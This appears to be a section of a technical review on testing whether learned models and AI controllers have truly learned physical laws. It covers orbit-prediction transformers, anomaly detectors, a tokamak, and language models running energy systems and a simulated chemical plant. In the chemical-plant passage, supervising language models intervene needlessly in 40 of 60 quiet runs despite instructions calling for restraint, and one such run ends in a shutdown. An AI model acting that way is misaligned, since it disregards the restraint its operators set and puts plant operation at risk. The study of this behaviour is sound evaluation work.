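Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on a planet and applies to problems that don't involve ellipses. A model that has learned Newton's law should therefore be easier to adapt to predicting forces than one that has learned only the shapes of orbits.

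Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet does not move.

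They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a new task with a small amount of data. The task was to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, and they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The network predicted the forces poorly.

A larger version used thousands of simulated systems and only the strength of the force, which is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet's own mass barely affects its path, so a network can't work out m₁ from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. Within one system only the distance changes, so the network mainly had to learn how the force depends on r.

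Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of predictions, was used to find out what the model had learned. On five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance.

A strange formula could come from the search program itself. Gamella and colleagues ran a different symbolic regression program five times on light readings that follow a known law of polarisation, and got different formulas that fitted about equally well. On artificial data from the same law, every run found the correct formula. Vafa and colleagues controlled for this problem by giving the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The search program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions on all five samples. This makes it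 unlikely that the program caused the strange formulas, although the control gave it more accurate predictions to work with.

The same study suggests that such networks instead keep the information their training task needs and lose some of the rest. Networks trained on moves in the board game Othello almost always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A boiler model trained to predict the next temperature reading might likewise keep only what affects that reading in normal operation.

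#### Changing the architecture

Several groups have since tried to find out why the orbit network failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own initially random code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, and a network without a good map of space can't easily compute a distance, let alone a force.

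Liu and colleagues made three changes on a simpler set of orbits. They supplied positions as ordinary numbers, added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors, and shortened its input history to two positions. Two closely spaced positions are enough in Newtonian mechanics because they give the planet's location and velocity.

A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. When the network was given a history of two positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a probe for the dimensions of the ellipse reached 0.998. Lengthening the history had moved the network from something like Newton's description, in terms of force, to something like Kepler's, in terms of ellipses.

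The networks with long histories also made better forecasts. An engineer choosing by forecast error would therefore pick a network that fits ellipses, which could be the wrong choice for a fault. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer applies, but the law of gravitation still does. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this.

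There are two more reasons for caution. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, so the force depended only on position, which is easier to learn than the full law. They also chose a history of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Choosing a suitable history for a boiler would require knowing how long its metal and water store heat.

#### Changing the training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins but gave positions relative to the star. They also added a training term that makes the network's internal state change consistently with the planet's movement. After fine-tuning the network on 25 known forces per orbit, they scored its predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average rose from 0.337 to 0.544, equivalent to a constant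 error falling from 70 to 57 degrees.

The gain persisted without further training when the star's mass was doubled, with an average of 0.413 against 0.271. This is a weaker test of Newton's law than it seems, because a heavier star pulls harder but in the same direction. The force results also come from a single pretraining run.

In the same study, adding the new training term to the relative-position model, without any force labels, cut its position error by about a third and improved its force directions. But it also increased the drift in angular momentum in the forecast orbits from 0.45 to 0.73 on the study's scale, although angular momentum stays constant in a real orbit. A tester who checked only one of these measures would have misjudged the effect of the change.

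#### Changing the measurement

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 test sets from outside the training conditions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, and the network's internal representation of speed and distance weakened during fine-tuning.

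A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the 0.91 came from the network's processing. The 0.91 may be somewhat too high, though, because Internò and colleagues chose the layer to probe based on its results on the same 50 test sets.

Fine-tuning also made one model look better than it was. A network trained on simulations of exploding stars predicted them badly, and a linear probe for the energy was off by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, apparently because the network learned the energy during fine-tuning.

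Success or failure after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of whether a network has learned a law. A probe on an unchanged network avoids the problems of interpreting either result, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the network's predictions or commands depend on it. A boiler controller could encode the steam's enthalpy accurately and still compute its commands from the fuel flow alone. For a safety claim, a reuse test is best used to supplement tests of the controller's behavior.

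### Rescaling a number in the input

A model can receive a number without using it in its output. A simple test is to change the number, calculate what the new output should be, and compare that with what the model produces.

The best-known results of this kind concern vision-language models, which answer written questions about images and video. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) summarises them in arguing for specialised reactor controllers. Leading models scored only 50 to 53 per cent on basic questions about motion, even when given precise video and explicit physical values. Removing the video lowered the scores only slightly. When the testers rescaled the supplied values, the models often gave badly wrong answers, reverting to what is typical in the real world.

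Those scores are from 2025 models that much stronger ones have since replaced, so they are little evidence of what current models can do. The method is still useful. Removing the video showed that most of the score didn't depend on it, and rescaling the values showed that the models were relying on typical values instead. A model that estimates a car's speed from how fast cars usually go will be right fairly often, but it will be wrong when the car's speed is unusual.

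*PhysEditWorld* (2026) applied the same idea to a video-generating model, Wan2.2, using prompts that asked for gravity at 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times its normal strength. Before fine-tuning, the model produced almost no acceleration at any setting. After fine-tuning on scenes with varied gravity, the acceleration increased with the requested gravity in the example reported. Getting the order right is only a partial success, since the strongest setting should produce 40 times the acceleration of the weakest. The result is also not evidence of extrapolation, because the model was taught to respond to gravity using scenes with different values.

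On the boiler, a tester could vary the heat content of the gas. The original figure of 50,000 kJ/kg gives a minimum water-to-fuel ratio of 16. At 40,000 the minimum falls to 12.8, and at 55,000 it rises to 17.6. The model's answers, plotted against heat content, should lie on a straight line through the origin. A flat line at 16 would mean the model uses the typical value whatever the input. A line with half the correct slope would mean it adjusts for the change, but too little.

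It helps to include changes that should not affect the model's output, such as doubling both the fuel and the water. A model whose output changes whenever any input changes would pass the test on heat content but fail this one.

This test works only if the changed quantity is one of the model's inputs, and many controllers have no input for the heat content of the gas. As with any synthetic anomaly, the tester must also recalculate every reading that depends on that quantity. If the training data covered the whole range of heat contents, a model could pass by interpolating between examples.

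### Accepting cases that are unfamiliar but healthy

An alarm that goes off at anything new will catch every unfamiliar fault, so a test also needs healthy cases.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection*, tested a model of this sort on simulated aircraft engines from a NASA benchmark, C-MAPSS. Each simulated engine starts out healthy and runs until it fails. They trained the model only on readings from at least 125 cycles before failure. It gives each new stretch of readings a score that combines three things:

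- how badly the model predicts the next readings;
- how badly it reconstructs each sensor's readings from those of the other sensors;
- how far the engine's state lies from the centre of the healthy states.

An alarm goes off when the score exceeds the level that 95 per cent of a separate set of healthy readings stay below.

The model accepted 93 to 97 per cent of healthy readings from engines it had not trained on. Its scores also rose as engines wore out. On FD004, the subset with the most varied conditions and faults, the average score was 0.02 early in an engine's life, 1.3 in the middle and 8.7 near the end. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned how a normal engine behaves.

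A purely correlational model can do the same. One of the paper's baselines, which contains no physical relation, measures how far new readings lie from the nearest healthy readings in the training data. The table gives each method's AUC for separating healthy engines from those within 30 cycles of failure.

| Subset | Operating conditions | Healthy readings accepted by the model | AUC, model trained on healthy data | AUC, nearest healthy readings |
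|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 94.8% | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| FD002 | 6 | 95.8% | 0.917 | 0.991 |
| FD003 | 1 | 93.1% | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| FD004 | 6 | 97.1% | 0.984 | 0.996 |

The baseline did better on all four. On FD004 it was also slightly better at ranking the engines by wear, with a rank correlation of 0.66 against 0.61.

Nie and colleagues report a higher AUC for their model on FD004, 0.998, after calibration with abnormal examples. They state that the examples only moved the alarm threshold, but AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so something else must have changed. The AUCs they give for different numbers of examples match, to four decimal places, those they give elsewhere for different combinations of the score's three parts. The abnormal examples therefore seem to have also helped choose the combination, which would make the lower AUC the fairer comparison with the baseline.

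The acceptance rates are also less informative than they look. The threshold is designed to accept 95 per cent of healthy readings, so a rate near 95 per cent shows that the new engines resembled the old ones. Both sets came from the same simulator and ran under the same conditions, so the new engines probably fell within the range covered by the training data.

Nie and colleagues devised a harder test, in which they replaced a group of sensor readings in one healthy recording with the same sensors' readings from another. Each reading was normal in itself, but the combination might not be. On FD004, the alarm went off 9 per cent of the time when both recordings came from the same operating condition, and every time they came from different conditions. It also went off every time they left the readings unchanged but gave the model the wrong operating condition.

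Passing the mixing test rules out a model that checks each sensor separately. A model that has learned which readings usually occur together could still pass, because a mixture of two operating conditions never occurs in the data. The paper reports the mixing results only for its own model, so it isn't known whether the nearest-reading baseline would have passed too. The baseline probably would have caught many of the mixtures, since they lie far from every healthy example.

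A better test would use healthy cases outside the training support. On FD004, this could mean training on five of the six operating conditions and testing on healthy engines in the sixth. A model that measures distance from familiar readings should raise many false alarms there, while one that has learned how temperature, pressure and speed depend on one another should raise fewer, provided the dependence has the same form in the sixth condition.

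The rising scores have a similar weakness as evidence, because in these engines moving away from normal is the same as moving towards failure. The two differ in the boiler, where extra water raises a score that measures distance from normal but should lower one that measures the danger of overheating.

### A protocol for the boiler

Before testing the boiler, the engineers should calculate the result for each case under the fuel-range rule and under the minimum-ratio rule. They should drop the cases where the two results agree, unless a case serves another purpose. The table shows both results for the four tests. The stuck fuel valve is included for comparison.

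| Test | Fuel and water (kg/s) | Correct answer | Usual fuel range | Minimum ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld anomaly: stuck fuel valve | 9.5 and 136 | Unsafe (4,229 kJ/kg) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Intervention: cut the water by hand | 6 and 90 | Unsafe (4,086) | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reuse: how far to change the fuel to reach the limit | 6 and 80 | Cut by 1 kg/s | Raise by 0.375 kg/s | Cut by 1 kg/s |
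| Rescaled input: feedwater enthalpy of 1,300 instead of 1,086 | 6 and 102 | Unsafe (3,947) | Safe | Safe |
| Unfamiliar but healthy: high demand | 9 and 153 | Safe (3,733) | Unsafe | Safe |
| Unfamiliar but healthy: extra water | 6 and 120 | Safe (3,336) | Safe | Safe |

**Intervention.** The case in the table would overheat a real boiler, so it should be run in a simulator whose range extends beyond 3,900. A milder test can be run on the plant if the model outputs a safety margin instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. With the fuel at 6 kg/s and the water loop in manual mode, an operator lowers the water from 102 to 98 kg/s. The steam stays within its limit at 3,841, but the true margin, water minus 16 times fuel, falls from 6 to 2. A model that uses only the fuel flow will output the same margin as before.

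In the reuse test, the engineers leave the model unchanged and fit a simple readout that converts its margin into a new quantity, the change in fuel that would bring the steam exactly to its limit. The correct answer is the margin divided by 16. In the ordinary records, the formula "margin = fuel" gives the same values as the true margin, so the readout fits both perfectly. With the weak pump, the two margins differ, and the readout from the fuel-only model gives an increase in fuel for a boiler that is already overheating. The test adds little to the intervention for rules as simple as these, but it is more useful for a large network whose rule nobody can write down.

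**Rescaled input.** Both rules fail this test because the hotter feedwater raises the minimum ratio to 17.3. Only a model that has learned the full energy balance, with the feedwater's enthalpy as an input, will pass. The engineers can accept a failure if the safety claim covers only feedwater at 250 °C, but they then need some other protection against hotter feedwater.

Among the healthy cases, high demand distinguishes the two rules because only the fuel-range rule raises a false alarm. Extra water doesn't distinguish them, but it is worth keeping because it identifies a model that has learned only the old controller's ratio of 17.

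A trained network will seldom match either rule exactly, but the intervention can also measure how close it comes to each. Suppose its margin falls by 3 when the operator cuts the water by 4 kg/s. The correct fall is 4 and the fuel-only rule predicts none, so the network behaves like a mixture of three-quarters physical rule and one-quarter fuel-only rule. If that mixture holds further from the tested conditions, the network's margin at 6 kg/s of fuel will reach zero when the water has fallen to 94 kg/s instead of 96, by which time the steam is heading for 3,958. The same network would give the weak pump a margin of −10.5 and raise the alarm, so it would have passed a test on that fault alone.

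## Running the controller near its limits and through unfamiliar faults

The boiler protocol checks a model's answers one at a time. A controller that passes can still push a plant past its limits in a closed loop, because small errors can build up from step to step, or commands that each look safe can form an unsafe sequence. Engineers can find these failures only by running the controller long enough and close enough to the plant's limits for them to appear.

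### How small errors build up

Suppose each command is slightly wrong and moves the plant a distance δ from where it should be. Suppose also that, at each step, the plant and the controller together multiply any deviation left over from earlier steps by a factor a. After n steps the deviation is

e = δ × (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a)

Suppose each time step adds a deviation of δ and the control loop multiplies earlier deviations by a. If a is 0.5, the total deviation settles at 2δ. If a is 1.1, it passes 1,100δ after 50 steps. A test on stored records measures δ but gives no information about a.

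Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, compared the two kinds of test on a simulated tokamak, in which a controller sets coil voltages every millisecond to hold the plasma's current and shape. They trained neural networks to imitate a physics-based simulator, trained controllers inside those networks by reinforcement learning, and then ran the controllers in the original simulator under six conditions of 400 steps each. The table covers three of the networks, which were trained on different data.

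| What varied in the network's training data | Prediction error | Runs completed | Average share of run reached | Share reached in the failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

Of these three networks, the most accurate produced the controller that failed soonest. This is thin evidence, because each controller failed only one run, and the differences between the averages come entirely from those three runs, which ended after about 377, 273 and 173 milliseconds. A fourth network had the largest prediction error, 0.829, and its controller completed only four runs. So accurate predictions probably do no harm, but they don't guarantee good control. The first three controllers had identical completion rates, so testers have good reason to report the worst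 run as well as the completion rate.

Shi and colleagues also describe an earlier shot on the real machine. The plasma began to drift after a learned controller took over from a PID controller, although control inside the learned model had stayed within tolerance.

### One language model for three energy systems

A controller can also run for an hour on real equipment without coming near a limit. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues at the University of Illinois described a language model that operates a simulated nuclear reactor, boiler and turbine, along with a real generator. In the generator, a pump drives water through a tiny turbine to produce a few milliwatts.

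For each system, they collected 10,000 examples of a command and its result, using simulators for the first two and measurements for the third. A commercial language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote an explanation for each example. They then trained OLMo 3, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in two stages. It first learned to continue the records as ordinary text. It then learned to answer a request for power with an explanation and a command, and mistakes in the numbers counted double. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each system.

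| System | Requests | Average error, separate models | Average error, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor (simulated) | 4,500 | 0.84 MW | 0.75 MW |
| Turbine (simulated) | 1,200 | 0.45 MW | 0.49 MW |
| Generator (real), first command after each change of target | 91 | 0.74 mW | 0.62 mW |

One model can therefore learn all three tasks about as well as three models can. A weakness of the simulated results is that the same simulators supplied the training data. Each simulated test also ended after a single command, so none involved repeated feedback.

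The generator run did have feedback. Over 53.6 minutes, the target moved among ten levels between 0.05 and 12 milliwatts. The model issued five commands after each change of target, 455 in all, and its weights stayed fixed. The average error was 0.41 milliwatts. It fell from 0.62 on the first command after a change to 0.35 on the fifth, because the model could correct itself after each new reading. The model changed the pump setting 75 times after an error above 0.1 milliwatts, each time in the right direction. A second model, built on IBM's Granite 4.2, repeated the run with an average error of 0.21 milliwatts.

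This is good evidence of steady operation but little evidence of how the controller behaves near its limits. The pressure never exceeded 3.21 psi, and the automatic shut-off was set at 10 psi. The training records covered every pump setting and power up to about 14 milliwatts, so all the targets lay within the trained range. The timing also made control easier. The pump completed 90 per cent of a change in about 0.3 seconds, and commands came about 7 seconds apart, so the rig had settled before each new command and errors had little chance to build up.

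#### What the explanations and probes can tell an operator

The explanations are useful for checking arithmetic. In all 1,200 turbine tests, the flows in the explanation matched the flows in the command. The final fuel temperatures predicted in the reactor explanations were off by an average of 0.39 °C. But all 4,500 reactor explanations ended with the same assessment line, copied from the training records, so an operator can't use that line to tell a routine command from a risky one.

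Lee and colleagues also probed the model's internal activations. A linear probe always identified whether a request concerned the reactor or the turbine, and other probes recovered the requested power almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). The pretrained model already separated the three systems slightly more clearly than the trained model did, so the separation is not evidence that the trained model learned their physics.

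Another test changed the target reactor power by 1 per cent and measured the probability that each model still gave to its original answer. That probability fell to a little over half its former value for OLMo and to less than a quarter for Granite, about as far as when Granite's target was hidden. Some fall is desirable, since a new target calls for a new answer. None of these probes tested for the steam's enthalpy or its distance from the limit, which is what matters for a safety claim about the boiler.

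### The edge of the turbine's range

The turbine results come closer to a test of limits, mainly because of the targets that the evaluation left out. At the enthalpy limit of 3,900 kJ/kg, each kilogram of steam yields about 1.45 megajoules of electricity. A target of P megawatts therefore needs at least P/1.45 kg/s of water, and the simulator allows at most 155. The room between the two is

155 − P / 1.45

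This is why the permitted range shrinks from 51.5 kg/s at 150 megawatts to a little over 4 kg/s at 218.4, 0.2 kg/s at 224.5, and zero at 224.7.

The reported evaluation covers 24 bands of 50 targets each, from 60 to 218.4 megawatts. Lee and colleagues also ran a 25th band, from 218.4 to 225 megawatts, but excluded it. In that band, 39 of the joint model's 50 commands exceeded the enthalpy limit, as did 35 of the separate turbine model's. The simulator returned no output for those commands.

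All of these commands exceeded the limit by less than 1.5 per cent, so the steam would have reached at most 3,958 kJ/kg. Supplying about 2 per cent too little water for the fuel produces an error of that size. At 150 megawatts, a command near the middle of the permitted range could be off by that much and stay within the range. At 222 megawatts, 2 per cent of the water flow is about 3 kg/s, but the margin is less than 2 kg/s. The model may therefore have been no less accurate there than elsewhere, and exceeded the limit only because the margin was smaller than its usual errors.

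Training data was also scarce near the limit. If the simulator runs sampled the two flows evenly, only about 20 of the 10,000 turbine examples would have had a power above 218.4 megawatts. None of the examples showed a command that broke the limit, because the simulator gave no output for such commands.

Lee and colleagues justify the exclusion by saying that the limit belongs to the simulator and is "not a failure condition of the plant". They add that such targets leave almost no admissible commands. Both points are fair. About two of the 50 targets were probably above 224.7 megawatts, where no command could have satisfied the limit.

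The excluded band is the most informative part of the study for judging whether the model has learned a limit. In the other 24 bands, a model could satisfy the limit by copying typical combinations of fuel and water. The model had to place a command precisely only in the excluded band, where it failed on more than two-thirds of the targets. Counting those failures would have given a failure rate of 3.1 per cent over all 1,250 targets. The report would have been more useful if it had also listed how far each of the 1,200 valid commands stayed from the limit, since average error in megawatts does not measure that.

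Lee and colleagues' results cover normal operation within the tested ranges, and they leave faults, emergencies and distribution shift for later evaluation. Testing the turbine controller on faults would need a different model, because the current one's only input about the plant is the requested power. If the feedwater pump weakened and delivered 80 kg/s instead of 102, the model would continue to output the same two flow commands while the steam's enthalpy rose toward 4,461 kJ/kg. The generator model does receive measurements, so engineers could test it on faults straight away. Partly closing the rig's ball valve, which is normally fully open, would be a cheap and harmless way to do this.

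#### What more data changed

An earlier study by Lee and colleagues, first released in 2025, measured the effect of more training data under normal conditions. A small language model with 360 million parameters received a target power for a simulated reactor and replied with one control-rod command. The simulator executed the command, and the test counted as a success if the final power was within 5 per cent of the target.

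| Training examples | Within 5% of target | Errors above 10%, in 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 0 |

This is a large improvement. With no errors above 10 per cent in 2,000 tests, the true rate of such errors under the same conditions is probably below 0.15 per cent. The study calls the tests closed-loop because a simulator carried out the command, but the model never had to respond to the result. Lee and colleagues distinguish performance on the task, robustness within the sampled conditions and safety in deployment, and claim only the first two.

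The tokamak study gives reason not to expect the same gain outside those conditions. Shi and colleagues trained one network on data in which neither the physics nor the target current varied. When they increased its data from 500 runs to 5,000, its error fell from 0.345 to 0.135 under familiar conditions but rose from 0.960 to 1.060 under unfamiliar ones. Only the network trained on data that varied in both improved on average with every increase.

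### Reasoning models supervising a chemical plant

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models on disturbances that can shut a plant down. The models supervised the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant while its ordinary controllers kept running. A model received a summary of the plant's state whenever an alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. It replied with a diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action: changing a target, switching on an extra control loop, starting a prepared procedure, shutting the plant down or doing nothing.

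A program checked each action against fixed limits before it took effect. If the action changed a target or a control loop, the program also simulated the next six hours with and without it. These forecasts were better than any a real plant could have, because they started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance in progress.

The test had 13 scenarios, each run with three sets of sensor noise, for a total of 39 matched runs of 48 hours. In 15 runs, the ordinary controllers were sufficient on their own, and the right response was to do nothing. In another 15, the reactor pressure would reach its limit and shut the plant down unless somebody intervened. The other nine required a change in the product that the ordinary controllers could not deliver. The table compares the models with three alternatives: the ordinary controllers alone, the same controllers with all the extra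 loops on from the start, and a script of nine alarm rules that had the same summary, actions and checks as the models.

| Supervision | Runs completed, of 39 | Needless interventions, in 15 quiet runs | Final diagnosis correct | Average product (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, extra loops off | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| None, extra loops on | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Script of nine rules | 39 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
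| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The models and the script both rescued nearly every run that the ordinary controllers would have lost, so completing the run is too easy a test to separate them. Alhazmi also tried the same fixed response, without any model, on a wide range of further disturbances. Switching on the loops that cut production when the plant nears a limit kept the plant running under all five types of disturbance. A supervisor that always did this would score very well on completed runs without diagnosing anything.

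The other, more informative columns show that the models named the right cause far more often than the script and made more product. They made less product than the conventional controllers with all loops on, partly because they stayed further from the pressure limit. In the 15 dangerous runs, Sonnet-5 at high effort kept the average peak pressure at 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 for the conventional controllers and a limit of 3,000. To do this, it fed the reactor about 19 per cent less material, a large reduction for only 23 kPa of extra margin.

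The models' worst failing was unnecessary intervention. They intervened in 40 of the 60 quiet runs, in which the plant could correct any problem by itself, even though their instructions called for restraint and the summary included a six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. The plant kept running in 39 of those 40 runs, but in the other the intervention caused a shutdown.

#### Three shutdowns that the checks allowed

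Three of the 156 runs under the models ended in a shutdown. All three involved the liquid level in the stripper, the last vessel in the process:

- Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook an imbalance in the feed for a sticking valve. It changed several vessel levels before switching on the loop that corrects the imbalance, and the stripper overfilled at 11.6 hours.
- GLM-5.2 took five actions between 4.0 and 9.6 hours against a disturbance that needed none. They set off a slow oscillation, which drained the stripper at 16.5 hours.
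- In another run, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly and switched on the right loop. Half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened, and its later moves overfilled the stripper at 22.0 hours.

Every action that took effect in these runs had passed its checks. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the program rejected any other proposals in the first run.) The checks were inadequate because they covered one action at a time and only six hours ahead. Suppose a tank holds 10 units of liquid above its shutdown level, and each of three actions drains 1 unit in the first six hours and 3 more in the next six. If a supervisor takes all three within a few minutes, the six-hour forecasts show total losses of 1, 2 and 3 units, and every action passes. Twelve hours later the tank has lost 12 units and the plant has shut down.

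Better forecasting would not have helped, since the forecasts already used the exact state of the plant. In a real plant, forecasting errors would add to the problem. The practical lesson for testers is to let each run continue until the slowest vessel has settled, and to include sequences of actions as well as single ones. Removing the checks did not change the number of runs that Sonnet-5 completed at high effort, so its 39 successes are also no evidence that the checks work.

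### Does a published disturbance count as unfamiliar?

Alhazmi used only the benchmark's own disturbances and changes of target. The plant has been public since 1993, and in 1996 the control engineer N. L. Ricker published the loops that bring it back under control. The three language models' training text may well include accounts of both. Nobody had fine-tuned the models on this plant or shown them worked examples, so the disturbances were new to them as control tasks but may have been familiar from the literature.

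Some evidence suggests that the model was not relying on simple recall. Sonnet-5 at high effort got the first diagnosis right in only 10 of 39 runs, so it usually needed more readings to identify the cause. Some scenarios also combined two disturbances, or a disturbance with a change of target, and those exact combinations are less likely to appear in print.

Even if the models had read nothing about the plant, the test's designers had prepared for these disturbances. The list of 12 diagnoses contained the right causes, and the list of actions contained the remedies. Alhazmi also revised the plant summary after the first version led Sonnet-5 to leave a product 13.6 percentage points off its target. The revised summary stated the deviation from target explicitly, and the error on the same scenario fell to 0.2 points. The revision was sensible, but the scenario no longer tests a problem that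 the designers hadn't met.

A newly designed plant makes it easier to test language models on unfamiliar faults, because there is no published account of its faults for the models to learn from. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated reactor and distillation column that makes acetone, and tested language models on 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. Without a supervising model, the plant stopped in 18 of the scenarios. With a supervising model and a check on each action it proposed, the plant stopped in between 5 and 8 scenarios for three of the four models tested.

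The faults were ordinary, though, such as a failed pump with a spare beside it or a condenser that loses its cooling, and a database of the plant's equipment supplied candidate remedies. The scenarios therefore test whether a model can apply familiar engineering knowledge to an unfamiliar layout, which is a useful ability but a weaker one than coping with an unfamiliar mechanism. The simulation also paused while each model generated its reply, whereas a real plant would keep running.

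Some faults may have no good remedy. Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated could save the plant in four of the scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling. Testers should evaluate the possible actions in this way before scoring any controller. Otherwise they can't tell whether a controller missed a remedy or had none available.

Withholding a fault from a language model takes more than leaving it out of the fine-tuning data. A tester can remove the plant's name and rename its sensors to see how much the score depends on the model recognizing the plant. The tester can also take the fault off the list of diagnoses, or leave out its prepared remedy, to see how much the score depends on help the designers built in. The split pipe is a good fault to use for both, because it adds a flow that the plant's equations leave out.

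### Correcting after the fault

A controller that extrapolates gives the right command at the first unfamiliar reading. Adaptation, in which the controller is allowed to go wrong and then adjusted using the measured error, needs a different test.

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, studied it on simulated walking robots. They trained a policy on a healthy robot, froze it, and introduced faults only afterwards. A second program, the corrector, adds a small adjustment to each of the frozen policy's commands. It works in four steps:

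1. Before deployment, engineers record how the healthy robot's joints move through each phase of its stride.
2. During operation, the corrector compares each joint's position q and speed q̇ with the recording at the same phase. The combined error is r = (q̇_recorded − q̇) + Λ × (q_recorded − q), where Λ sets the weight of the position error.
3. It computes its adjustment as a weighted sum of 2,500 fixed features of the joint readings, and changes the weights in proportion to r.
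4. A separate rule gives the corrector more influence while the robot's performance stays below its best level, and otherwise lets that influence fade.

The table shows the average total reward per episode, where higher is better. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a plane. The third column shows results for a policy that trained with random faults, and the fourth shows results for a policy that trained with labelled faults and estimates which fault is present.

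| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | Trained with faults | Estimates the fault | Frozen policy with corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| HalfCheetah, damped joints | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, high friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid, damped joints | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
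| Humanoid, high friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

The corrector raised HalfCheetah's reward by 66 per cent over the three faults combined. The paper reports 53 per cent for the humanoid, but the figures in its table work out to 67 per cent. The humanoid results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5,600 to 7,900.

Training with disturbances is an alternative, but its results are mixed. It helped the humanoid but made HalfCheetah worse under two of the three faults. The harm was greater in the tokamak study, where controllers trained with random disturbances added to their commands completed 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 for controllers trained without them. One noise setting is too little evidence to reject the method, but training with disturbances does not guarantee that a controller is robust.

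The corrector has limits that matter more for a boiler than for a simulated robot. Because it learns from errors, some error has to come first. When the boiler's pump weakens, the steam's enthalpy climbs from 3,733 towards 4,461. Suppose it covers the gap exponentially with a time constant of one minute. Then

h(t) = 4,461 − 728 × e^(−t/60)

and it passes 3,900 after about 16 seconds. A controller that applies the minimum ratio would cut the fuel as soon as the water meter dropped. An adaptive one has 16 seconds to find the same answer by trial. If it issued a command every 7 seconds, as the generator model did, it would have two attempts.

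The size of the adjustment is a second limit. Jayasinghe and colleagues cap it to prevent wild commands, and they offer no formal guarantee of stability beyond that. The cap also restricts which faults the corrector can fix. The pump fault requires cutting fuel from 6 to 5 kg/s, or 17 per cent. A corrector that could change the fuel by only 10 per cent would leave the steam at about 4,120. Another safeguard suppresses any adjustment that works against the frozen policy's command overall. If an actuator fault reversed the effect of that command, the safeguard would block the adjustment the robot needed.

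None of the faults in the study affected a sensor. The corrector's error signal depends on the joint readings, so a drifting joint sensor could make the corrector push an otherwise healthy robot off course.

On the humanoid, the corrector helped with mild and moderate faults, but under some severe ones the robot did worse with it than without it. Jayasinghe and colleagues limited the motor and joint faults to the humanoid's lower body. Comparable faults in every joint made the robot collapse almost at once, with or without the corrector, leaving no time to adapt.

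Total reward over an episode is a poor measure of safety for such a controller, because a good recovery can outweigh a dangerous first few seconds. On the boiler, testers should record the steam's peak enthalpy from the start of the fault, how long the enthalpy stays above the limit and whether it returns below it. They should also run the same fault with the adaptation switched off. If the controller still stays within the limit, ordinary feedback or extrapolation was enough, and the test is not evidence that the adaptation works.

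## Building known physics into the model, and how much it helps

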